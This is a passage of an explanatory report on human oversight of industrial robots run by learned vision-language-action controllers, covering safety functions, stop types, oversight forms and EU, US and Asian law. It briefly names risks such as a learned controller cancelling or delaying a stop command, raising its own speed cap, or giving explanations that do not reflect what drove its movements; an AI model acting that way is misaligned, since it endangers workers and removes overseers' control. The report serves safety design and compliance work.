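# Human oversight and override of AI-driven industrial robots working alongside people

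## Learned robots in shared workspaces and the forms of human oversight

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools in a workplace closed to the public. For most of the history of industrial robots, people programmed every movement in advance and used fences to keep others out of reach. Some robots now share space with workers, and some have a learned controller, meaning that a trained model determines their actions instead of a written program. Human oversight is the set of arrangements people use to keep such a robot within limits. It includes human override, which is any means by which a person stops, slows, corrects or takes over the robot when its controller would do otherwise.

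ISO 10218-2, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for robot applications (ISO, 2025), defines three terms, each including the one before. The robot is the arm and its control. The robot system adds the end-effector, the gripper or tool at the end of the arm. The robot application adds the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding machinery. Most of the danger depends on the application. ISO gives the examples of an arm carrying a hot metal bolt and one carrying a large box of paper tissues, where the bolt is the harmful load even though it is smaller.

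### Fences, shared space and learned control

People stay out of a fenced installation while the robot runs automatically, though a trained worker may go inside with the robot still active for some jobs, such as programming it. Guards, light curtains (rows of beams that detect an intrusion) or scanners protect the area, and in most cases the robot goes to a safe state by itself when a worker enters, according to OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors. The fence is optional, because a finished "robot cell" is one that protects people from the risks, whether through guards, scanners or the robot's own safety functions, as Nelson Shea (2025) notes in *Warning! Explicit Content*.

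In a collaborative application, people and the robot are in the same safeguarded space during part of the task. IDEC, a maker of safety components, quotes this definition from the 2025 standard and adds that ISO has dropped the term "collaborative robot". ISO (2025) explains in Part 1 of the standard, which covers the robot alone, that only an application can be validated as collaborative. For example, an arm sold as harmless becomes dangerous if someone bolts a blade to it. OSHA describes three techniques for sharing the space. The robot can slow and stop as a person approaches, move only under a worker's guiding hand, or run with so little force that contact causes no injury.

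Whether a robot's movements come from a learned controller is a separate matter from whether a fence keeps people away from it. A learned controller can run behind a fence, and most conventional collaborative applications run an ordinary program.

At a hypothetical workbench, a fixed robot arm run by a learned controller hands parts to a worker. The arm moves at up to 1.0 m/s, with 15 kg of moving mass and a 2 kg load. At full speed, it travels 0.10 m in the 0.1 s its sensors and controls take to react, then another 0.15 m in the 0.3 s it takes to stop. From detection to standstill, that is 0.4 s and 0.25 m. One supervisor, a person assigned to watch the robots or be responsible for them, oversees several such benches.

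### From camera image to motor command

The controller at this bench is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which has learned to turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. Designs vary, but a typical cycle runs as follows.

When the worker asks for the next bracket, cameras photograph the bench. Software cuts each picture into small square patches, then converts each patch and each fragment of the worker's sentence into a list of numbers. A large neural network combines these lists and outputs an action. Its developers trained it on images and text, and then on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person steering. The action is commonly seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for how far it opens. Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) pick each number from a fixed set of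 values, much as a language model picks its next word. Others start from random numbers and refine them over several passes into a short run of movements.

The remaining steps are conventional. Software calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper in the requested place, and the motor drives adjust the current to each joint many times a second until the arm reaches those angles. The cameras then take a new picture and the cycle repeats.

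A programmed robot, by contrast, gets its movements from a trained worker, who uses a portable control unit called a teach pendant to move the arm through the task at no more than 250 mm/s. The controller stores the positions as a list that anyone can read. OSHA uses the term "attended program verification" for the stage at which a person stands within the robot's reach and checks the programmed task at full speed. One such run covers much of what the robot will ever do, but OSHA considers the movement predictable only if the workpiece and the environment stay constant, and warns that complex programs contain rare movements that surprise people.

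The environment is never constant for a VLA, because the picture is part of the input. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 possible values for each of three colours, can take 256 to the power of 150,528 forms, a number with more than 360,000 digits. Nearly all of these are noise, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to test. A shadow or a sleeve can slightly alter the robot's action, which changes the next picture, so two runs that began alike can diverge. Where the model starts from random numbers, even an identical picture can lead to a different movement. Watching even a hundred successful handovers therefore shows only a sample of the robot's possible behaviour.

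The arm still cannot reach beyond its own length or move faster than its motors allow, and engineers can restrict its reach and speed further without predicting its movements.

### Learned robots in factories in 2026

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). More than 600,000 were new installations, 59% of them in China. The total includes all industrial robots, whether or not their controllers are learned.

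The most visible newcomers are humanoids, and most published cases are trials. In June 2026, BMW Group (2026) announced that Figure AI's humanoid Figure 03 would demonstrate a new use at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, in the United States. Torka, of BMW's press office, describes the task as logistics sequencing and says it follows a successful deployment of the earlier Figure 02. In Leipzig, BMW Group tested Hexagon's humanoid AEON in December 2025, and planned a further test from April 2026 and a pilot phase from that summer. Mercedes-Benz has tried the humanoid Apollo on repetitive logistics and manufacturing tasks in Berlin, according to Robophilosophy's *BMW Deploys Figure 03 in Spartanburg*.

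Outside observers are less optimistic. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reports that experts warn the machines may not deliver the efficiency their proponents claim. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories* (2026) describes a widening gap between practical robots and the humanoids in the headlines.

The carmakers' descriptions of the tasks do not show whether workers and these humanoids are within reach of each other at the same time. Mercedes-Benz says its robot "supports employees", but that could describe a robot filling racks in an empty aisle. The descriptions are therefore weak evidence that close sharing of space is already routine. A robot's form, whether humanoid or fixed arm, also does not establish whether it uses a learned controller.

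### Task controller and safety functions

A robot application has two kinds of control, the task controller and the safety functions. The task controller, which at the illustrative bench is the VLA, selects the next movement. The safety functions limit what the robot can do, whatever the task controller selects. A safety function, such as stopping the robot when a person comes near, is a function of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury.

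OSHA defines a limiting device as one that stops all robot motion and is independent of both the control program and the application programs. Because of this separation, the device should still stop the robot if the task controller issues a wrong command.

Designers have to specify a safety function far more precisely than anyone can specify a VLA. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), lists what the current standard for safety-related controls requires them to specify, including the triggering event, the reaction, the permitted response time, the operating modes in which the function is active and the conditions for a restart. At the illustrative bench, one testable requirement might be that when the scanner detects a person inside a marked zone, the arm stops within 0.4 s and stays still until the zone is clear.

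A handover needs the worker's hand near the gripper, so this bench would also need a function that holds the arm to a low speed close to the person. Even an arm that stays within every speed limit can offer a part with its sharp edge forward, or let go before the worker has a grip. This is residual risk, the risk that remains after design measures and safeguards have been applied, and a person's judgement can help address it. Some designs also place a safety filter between the two kinds of control. The filter is software that alters or blocks a proposed action that would break a safety limit.

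### Performance levels

Safety functions can fail too, and engineers grade their reliability with a performance level (PL) from a to e. The grade covers the whole chain from the sensor through the logic to the parts that control motor power. IDEC gives the band for level a, and Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives the band for level e. The table gives the levels between them.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in about |
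|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours (1.1 years) |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 hours (38 years) |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |

The figures in years assume continuous operation. A dangerous failure removes the protection, but it leads to injury only if a person is in the wrong place. The rates look low for one machine, but a thousand level d functions, all at the upper limit of the failure rate allowed for that level, would produce a dangerous failure about every six weeks.

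ISO's 2011 edition required performance level d for nearly every safety function. The 2025 edition sets a default level for each function, and a designer may depart from it after a fuller risk assessment. According to the defaults reproduced in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a protective stop, which the safety system triggers automatically, needs level d, while an emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand, needs only level c. Products can exceed the defaults. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-Rated Stop Function* lists 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for the emergency stop, which is level e, and 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ for the protective stop, which is level d.

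Doosan's figure for the emergency stop covers only what happens after someone presses the button. It leaves out the chance that nobody presses it, or that somebody presses it half a second late. When a fast robot is within arm's length of a person, those chances are much larger than one in ten million, so Doosan's figures don't show that the emergency stop is the better protection.

A performance level does not transfer to the VLA either. A learned controller can choose a bad movement even when every component works as built, so its hardware failure rate is of little use in predicting its mistakes. DGUV also notes that the standard's software section has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. The straightforward approach is to keep the learned controller out of the safety functions and ensure that those functions work without it.

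### Forms of oversight

People can oversee a robot in four main ways, which differ in when the person acts and how much attention the job takes.

Requiring a person to approve each action gives the most control but slows the robot the most. If a vision-language-action (VLA) model updates its commands several times a second, a person has no time to judge each one, so approval has to cover a larger unit, such as a whole handover. For example, a screen shows which bracket the arm will fetch, and the arm waits until the worker presses a button. An older, physical form of approval is the enabling device, a three-position switch held by a worker who programs a robot from within its reach. The robot can move only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position, so it stops if the worker lets go or clenches in fright.

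Another form of oversight is to let the robot run while a person watches and can stop it. This suits tasks in which trouble develops slowly and visibly. At the illustrative benches, the supervisor's attention is limited, and someone who divides it evenly among five benches leaves each one unwatched for 48 seconds of every minute.

Calling a person only when needed saves their attention. When the system detects a problem, such as a failed grasp or an unfamiliar scene, it pauses and sends an alert. But if the system fails to detect a fault, it doesn't call anyone.

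Limits set beforehand work without anyone's attention at the moment of danger. Before the robot starts, the integrator fixes the speeds, zones, forces and perhaps the list of permitted tasks. This is still human oversight, even when no human is present, and it may be the only form quick enough for movements that take a fraction of a second. However, it requires someone to anticipate the harm.

Most applications will need a mixture of forms of oversight. The example bench could have a fixed speed cap, a worker who requests each part, a supervisor who answers calls, and an emergency stop that both people can reach.

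### Stops, corrections and takeovers

Four interventions are easy to confuse, and only three of them are human override.

The safety system triggers a protective stop, after which work can resume in an orderly way. The OPC Foundation, an industry body for data exchange between machines, cites ISO's earlier definition, under which such a stop retains the program logic to make restarting easier. A robot running a written program then continues from where it left off. A robot controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model instead takes a new picture and computes a new action, because it has no program line to return to. The new action may differ from the one the stop interrupted, so a worker who expects the old movement to continue may be wrong.

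People use an emergency stop to avert actual or impending danger. ABB tells its customers in *Robot stopping functions* (ManualsLib) that the emergency stop supplements safeguarding and must not replace it. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 standard also requires a separate normal stop for uses such as ending a shift, partly so that people do not use the emergency stop for routine purposes.

A correction changes what the robot does without ending the task. For example, a worker may push the arm aside, reject a part or say "lower". A spoken correction passes through the same vision-language-action (VLA) model that made the error, and the model may misinterpret it. The model also processes a spoken "stop" as an instruction, so saying it does not trigger an emergency stop.

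In a takeover, a person takes direct control of the robot, either on site or remotely. This can free a jammed part when no automatic routine can, but a remote operator may not see someone standing beside the arm. DGUV reports that designers must by default restrict remote access so that it doesn't endanger people who go unnoticed in the hazard zone. OSHA describes a related rule, called single point of control, under which nobody can start or override the robot's motion from one station while another is controlling it.

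### Who does what

The robot maker supplies the arm, its stopping functions and the information others need to use them safely. ISO treats the robot at this stage as partly completed machinery. The integrator turns the robot into a working application, assesses the risks, chooses the safeguards and sets the safety functions. According to OSHA, the maker and integrator are responsible for most of the safeguarding, and the employer adds procedures, supervision and training.

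The employer has to verify the integrator's work and keep the application in the state that the integrator validated. Standards call the employer the "user", which can be mistaken for the worker at the machine. Many companies buy the equipment and act as their own integrator, and Nelson Shea warns that they may wrongly think the integration requirements do not apply to them. The legal duties of each role differ by jurisdiction.

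Learned control also involves whoever trains and updates the model, a party that these lists do not single out. This may be the robot maker, the integrator or an outside supplier, and the work may continue after installation. BMW Group says development of the Spartanburg humanoid runs in parallel at the plant and at Figure AI. As a routine check, OSHA recommends comparing checksums, short codes that a computer calculates from the safety settings, to see whether anyone has altered those settings since the last inspection. But a new version of the model could change every movement of the arm without changing the checksum.

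The supervisor answers calls, monitors the robot when the plan requires it, and decides whether work resumes. The worker at the bench is usually the closest to an emergency stop and the first to sense that something is wrong. But that worker is also busy with another task, such as assembling brackets, and may not have been told to monitor the robot.

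## What law and standards require

Product law binds whoever supplies a robot, and workplace law binds the employer who uses it. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. In the European Union (EU), *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, includes product rules written specifically for machines that learn. It applies from 20 January 2027. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and China rely mainly on broader machine-safety duties and on national versions of one international robot standard.

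### Finding the rules for a given robot

Until 20 January 2027, machinery in the EU is governed by Directive 2006/42/EC, the Machinery Directive, which each member state has turned into national law. The Directive requires emergency stops but has no provisions on machine learning. Member states must still allow the sale of machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the Directive before 20 January 2027. The law that applies to a robot application depends on the date of the finished application. If a company buys an arm in 2025 and builds it into a handover bench in March 2027, the bench is a new machine and must meet the Directive's replacement, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230.

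Most duties fall on the manufacturer, which under European Union law includes a company that builds a machine for its own use. A robot arm on its own is partly completed machinery, so its maker supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation. Whoever completes the application assesses the risks, signs the declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. At the illustrative bench, that person or company would normally be the integrator, or the factory if it does its own integration.

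An employer can also become the manufacturer of an existing machine by making a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. For example, if a factory replaces the written program on an old robot arm with a vision-language-action model (VLA), and the arm then needs a scanner that can't be connected without altering the safety controls, the factory takes on the manufacturer's duties. It probably does not if the existing fence still contains every movement.

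Factory trials get no general exemption. The European Union's machinery rules exclude machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, but a humanoid robot on trial in a car plant does not fit that description well.

### Emergency stops

Annex III of the Regulation contains the mandatory safety requirements. A manufacturer must meet each requirement that covers a hazard present on the machine. If the state of the art makes a requirement's objective unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to that objective as possible.

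Section 1.2.4.3 requires at least one emergency stop device with which people can avert actual or impending danger. The European Union allows two exceptions:

- machinery on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not make possible the special measures that the risk requires
- portable hand-held or hand-guided machinery.

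The exception for portable machinery suits tools such as drills and grinders, and is unlikely to cover a fixed arm that a worker sometimes guides by hand. The other exception would not easily cover the illustrative bench either. Pressing a button would not make the arm brake faster than a protective stop does, but the protective stop acts only on what its sensors detect. If the arm traps a worker's sleeve in a place where the worker's hand is supposed to be, the worker may be the only one to notice, and pressing the button then stops the arm sooner.

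An emergency stop device must be easy to identify, see and reach, and it must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. After someone presses it, the stop command must remain in effect until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The device must work in every operating mode. European Union law also requires that it only back up other safeguards, so a manufacturer cannot use it as a substitute for a scanner.

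Two general rules on control systems matter particularly for learned controllers. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command, so the VLA must not be able to cancel or delay the command. The machine also must not drop or throw what it is holding, so the gripper at the illustrative bench must keep hold of the 2 kg part when the arm stops.

### Task limits and corrections

Section 1.2.1 has further rules for machines that can work at different levels of autonomy and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Experts disagree about whether this phrase covers a model that no longer learns after training. Where the rules apply, the control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.

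An engineer can define the movement space in coordinates and enforce it outside the learned controller. The task is harder to define because a VLA accepts instructions in ordinary language. If the task at the illustrative bench is handing over parts, it covers a worker's request for a bracket but not a request to hold a panel still while he drills into it. The model may well attempt the second request anyway. The manufacturer can restrict the instructions that the robot accepts, or define the task more broadly and assess the risks of everything in it.

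It must also be possible "at all times" to correct the machine to maintain its inherent safety. The European Union does not specify who makes the correction, how, or how fast. This requirement could mean that a worker can intervene during a movement, or that the manufacturer can fix faulty behaviour after delivery. A cautious manufacturer would provide for both. On either reading, a person need not be able to correct every movement before it causes harm, which no design could guarantee at 1.0 m/s.

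Under Section 1.2.1, which applies to all control systems, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine may alter settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase. A controller that keeps learning on the job therefore may not raise its own speed cap. The section also includes record-keeping duties for safety software.

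### Monitoring and communication

The ergonomics rules in section 1.1.6 require manufacturers to reduce fatigue and psychological stress to the minimum possible, taking into account principles that include "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This principle comes from the old Directive and applies to all machinery, whether or not it learns. It does not ban monitoring outright, but a manufacturer whose main safeguard is a supervisor watching five benches for a whole shift would find it hard to reconcile that with the rule.

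The European Union also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour, where relevant, to respond to people adequately and appropriately, and to tell operators in a comprehensible way what they are going to do and why. On the illustrative bench, a lamp could show what the robot will do next by marking where the next bracket will arrive. Explaining why the robot makes a movement is harder, because the explanation a VLA generates may not describe what led to the movement.

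Section 1.3.7 also requires manufacturers to adapt protection against contact with a machine and against the stress of working with it, depending on whether people merely share its space or interact with it.

### Remote supervision of mobile robots

The Regulation's most specific rules on human supervision cover autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines that have a mode in which they perform their essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. These rules do not cover the fixed arm at the illustrative bench, but they would probably cover the same arm on a self-driving base that travels between benches, as well as a walking humanoid that works without a permanent operator.

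Where relevant, such a machine needs a supervisory function. The European Union defines this as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and sends limited orders. The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position, and an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active.

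The supervisory function may allow the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These actions must be available only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself even while following a remote order. The supervisory function does not permit the supervisor to steer the arm manually, for example to free a jammed part. That requires a separate remote control, which has its own requirements.

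### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met. The measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to put in place, or both.

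Article 14 also lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to spot anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

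Article 26 places separate duties on the deployer. These include assigning oversight to competent, trained people and informing workers before the system comes into use, according to *Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), slides from the German machine builders' association VDMA.

Few learned robot controllers would count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Under Article 6(1), an AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component (or is itself the product) and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. A vision-language-action (VLA) model that only chooses how to hand over brackets is there to automate a task, and the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act make clear that automation alone is not a safety function. Under the amendments, a component still counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people, and a VLA might fit that definition. But an industrial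 robot does not normally need a third-party assessment, so the VLA would still not be high-risk under Article 6(1).

A learned camera system that detects workers and triggers the protective stop is a more likely candidate. The result would be odd at the illustrative bench, because Article 14 would cover the camera system, whose mistakes a person can rarely catch in time, but not the VLA, whose choice of part or grip a person might well want to overrule.

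### How machinery left the Act's direct regime

The Act's high-risk duties were due to reach machinery in August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed that arrangement. The regulation is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, and entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 14 has therefore never applied directly to a robot, and as the law stands it will not apply directly to one classified as high-risk under Article 6(1).

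The European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products in Section B, such as the classification rule and a new article on testing in real-world conditions. The European Union also ordered the European Commission to write corresponding requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block within two months, or within four if either extends the period.

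The new requirements must reflect both Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which includes Article 14, and the Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They are to apply by 2 August 2028. Until the EU recognises AI standards made for machinery, manufacturers may rely on standards recognised under the AI Act.

Supporters of the change argue that it avoids duplicate work. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should no longer have to assess an AI safety component under one law and then the complete machine under another. It says lawmakers aimed to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them.

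It is unclear how much work would have been duplicated without the change. In the recitals of the amending law, the European Union acknowledges that the AI Act complements product legislation without duplicating it and already lets companies include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) also include guidance, written before the change, that would let a body approved for machinery check the AI Act's requirements without full approval under that Act. The saving may come more from dealing with one set of rules and authorities than from avoiding a second inspection.

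In November 2025, more than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions warned in a joint statement about EU digital law in general that the wider package would weaken existing protections. For people who work beside robots, the strongest objection concerns the employer's duties. Article 26 no longer applies directly to high-risk systems in machinery, and it is missing from the list of provisions that the delegated acts must reflect. A manufacturer may therefore have to make oversight possible without any AI-specific rule obliging the employer to appoint a competent person to carry it out.

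Older workplace law fills part of this gap. Directive 89/391/EEC, the EU's framework law on safety at work, requires employers to train workers and consult them about the safety consequences of new technology. It does not specifically require employers to assign a person to oversee an AI system. The AI Act still covers some factory AI directly. For example, software at the bench that monitored and evaluated the worker's performance could be high-risk as an employment system, with duties from 2 December 2027.

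The Commission has not yet decided what the new requirements will contain, and EUROGIP notes that their real effect will depend on this. Between January 2027 and August 2028, manufacturers will work with the Machinery Regulation's provisions, which are shorter than Article 14 and do not mention automation bias.

### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving" behaviour, although two sets of duties depend on the term: the design rules on task limits, correction and communication, and compulsory third-party assessment of systems that perform safety functions through machine learning and whose behaviour is at least partly self-evolving. Most industrial models learn during training and then run with fixed parameters. The term covers these models if it includes any behaviour that came from learning, but not if the behaviour must continue to evolve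 after training.

Intertek (2025) takes the broad view, arguing that the risk comes from the unpredictability of learned behaviour, which freezing the parameters does not remove. A neural network that detects anomalies would thus qualify even if it never changed after delivery. Intertek sells testing and certification and stands to gain from this reading, but its engineering point is sound, because a frozen network can still misjudge a new scene.

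The wording favours the narrow view that not every trained model is self-evolving. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. If every trained model counted as self-evolving, the second property would add nothing to the first. The European Union also requires manufacturers to assess hazards they can foresee from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its life, which makes most sense for behaviour that changes after sale.

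Recital 55, in the Regulation's introductory explanation, leaves the matter open. It excludes software from third-party assessment if the software cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network no longer learns, but nobody programmed its functions in the ordinary sense. Gorenflos López places such cases on a spectrum between two extremes and suggests that official guidance might settle the question.

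By November 2026, the editors of the guide to the EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) had still not agreed on the text about AI safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November, on subjects such as vibration and protection against corruption of software. The guide will not be binding, so the courts will have the final say on what the regulation requires.

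### When a third party must assess the robot

The route to the CE mark depends on whether and where Annex I of the Regulation lists the product. For products in Part A, a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a member state, must always be involved. It may examine a sample of the design, audit the manufacturer's full quality system or verify a single machine. For products in Part B, the manufacturer can do the assessment alone only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Manufacturers of unlisted machinery assess it themselves. Neither part lists industrial robots as such.

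At the illustrative bench, using a VLA to choose movements does not require a notified body under either reading, as long as conventional safety functions stop and limit the arm. The dispute is over learned models that perform a safety function. For example, if a camera system with a frozen neural network detects the worker and triggers the protective stop, then under the broad reading that system belongs in Part A and needs a notified body.

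On the narrow reading, the result depends on whether the camera is sold separately. A camera sold separately as a device for detecting people is in Part B, so self-assessment is lawful only if standards fully cover it. In April 2026 experts were still worried about gaps in the standards on AI, according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), so a notified body would probably be necessary even on this reading. If the integrator develops the camera system as part of the bench and never sells it separately, no outside assessment would be compulsory. The dispute has the greatest practical effect in this second case, where a manufacturer who guesses wrong could put an unlawfully marked machine into service.

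Even in Part A, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advises that only the embedded learning system needs assessment, not the complete machine. A certificate for the camera therefore doesn't show that the handover is safe. Assessors may also be scarce. In *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, the Danish Technological Institute (DTI) describes itself as one of the few organisations in Europe approved for this work. It gives a camera that detects people around robots as an example of AI used for a safety function.

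### The status of ISO 10218

*Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary from the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, explains that the Regulation sets objectives and harmonised standards supply most of the technical detail. A standard is harmonised when a European standards body adopts it at the Commission's request. Once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The manufacturer may choose another method, but then has to show that it is good enough.

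ISO 10218:2025 is the main standard for industrial robots, with Part 1 for the robot maker and Part 2 for the integrator. The new edition includes guidance on collaborative applications, such as limits on contact force, that ISO used to publish separately. A separate draft covers robots that must balance, such as humanoids.

Publication by ISO alone does not give a standard legal effect in the EU, so manufacturers have to check whether the Official Journal lists the edition they are using, under which law, and with what restrictions. The European Commission reported in April 2026 that a review of about 670 machinery standards was nearly complete and that it would add restrictions where necessary, especially for newer requirements such as AI safety. A robot standard could therefore support a presumption of conformity for braking or guarding but not for the behaviour of a learned controller.

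International standards and EU law can also diverge. At the same meeting, France argued that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk assessment, would accept alternatives to physical guards that the Regulation does not allow. The experts agreed that the draft should align better with the Regulation. This matters for robots without fences, because their designers rely on such alternatives.

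### United States

The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade association, publishes ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218:2025. The first two parts adopt the ISO text with national changes, and a third part is for employers, whom ISO 10218 does not address directly. Following the standard is voluntary under federal law unless a contract requires it.

Federal workplace law has no standard specific to industrial robots, and no agency has to approve a robot before it is sold. Employers must meet general rules on machine guarding and on isolating energy during maintenance. Section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 also gives them a general duty to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

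Voluntary standards can carry legal weight through these duties. To prove a breach of the general duty, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a feasible way to reduce it existed. A published robot standard can be evidence of both. The guarding rule in 29 CFR 1910.212 also requires guards at the point of operation to conform with any appropriate standards. An employer who ignores R15.06 does not automatically break the law, but may struggle to justify that decision after an accident.

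None of these provisions specifically requires human oversight of a learned controller. An inspector would ask whether the lack of an override left workers exposed to a recognised hazard that the employer could feasibly have reduced.

### United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and China

Britain's Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 are still based on the EU's old Machinery Directive, while Northern Ireland follows EU machinery law. The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 require employers in Great Britain to provide readily accessible emergency stop controls where appropriate. An exception similar to the EU's applies when the nature of the hazard and the normal stopping time make such a control unnecessary.

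Japan's Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health requires employers to fence off a working robot, or take similar measures, where contact could endanger workers. A 2013 government notice allows work without a fence if a risk assessment shows no such danger or the robot application meets the ISO standards. For work such as teaching a robot from inside its range, the Ordinance requires the employer to make sure that the worker, or a person watching the worker, can stop the robot immediately if something goes wrong.

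South Korea's Rules on Occupational Safety and Health Standards require a fence at least 1.8 m high around a robot, or sensing devices where a fence is impossible. Employers need neither if the labour minister accepts that the robot meets Korean or international safety standards. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI, but the fields it lists do not specifically include factory robots.

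China has made its versions of ISO 10218 mandatory national standards, issuing GB 11291.1 in 2011 and GB 11291.2 in 2013. Both are based on editions older than the current ISO text.

### Duties by source and date

The table lists the duties most relevant to human oversight. "In force" means that the duty already applied in December 2026.

| Duty | Source | Who must act | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit an emergency stop, unless an exception applies | Machinery Directive, then Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.4.3 | Manufacturer | In force; under the Regulation from 20 January 2027 |
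| Avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration | Machinery Directive, then Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.6 | Manufacturer | In force; under the Regulation from 20 January 2027 |
| Keep self-evolving control within its task and movement space, and correctable at all times | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 | Manufacturer | 20 January 2027 |
| Communicate planned actions, for self-evolving machines where relevant | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.6 | Manufacturer | 20 January 2027 |
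| Provide a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machinery, where relevant | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 3.2.4 | Manufacturer | 20 January 2027 |
| Have a notified body assess self-evolving safety functions | Machinery Regulation, Article 25 and Annex I, Part A | Manufacturer | 20 January 2027 |
| Meet requirements reflecting AI Act Article 14, for high-risk AI in machinery | Delegated acts under Regulation 2026/1744 | Manufacturer | By 2 August 2028 |
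| Consult workers about new technology | Directive 89/391/EEC, through national law | Employer in the EU | In force |
| Remove recognised serious hazards | Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 5(a)(1) | Employer in the US | In force |
| Provide emergency stop controls where appropriate | Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 | Employer in Great Britain | In force |
| Fence the robot or meet the conditions for working without a fence | Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health | Employer in Japan | In force |
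| Fence the robot or use one that meets accepted standards | Rules on Occupational Safety and Health Standards | Employer in South Korea | In force |
| Meet the national robot safety standards | GB 11291.1 and GB 11291.2 | Robot maker and integrator in China | In force |

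## Identifying how people can be hurt

EU law requires manufacturers to meet each safety requirement that covers a hazard present on the machine, which means finding the hazards first. The usual method is the risk assessment set out in ISO 12100. The designer sets the machine's limits, lists the tasks and the people who do them, looks for hazardous situations in each task and estimates the risk of each one. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, and a hazardous situation arises when someone is where a hazard could hurt them. For example, a robot arm moving in a locked, empty room is a hazard, but it creates a hazardous situation only when a technician walks in.

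### From limits to an estimate of risk

The limits describe what the machine is for, where it can move and how long its parts last. The example bench is for handing over parts, but the designer must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a worker ducking under the arm to pick up a dropped screw. The space limits include everywhere the arm, the gripper and the load can reach.

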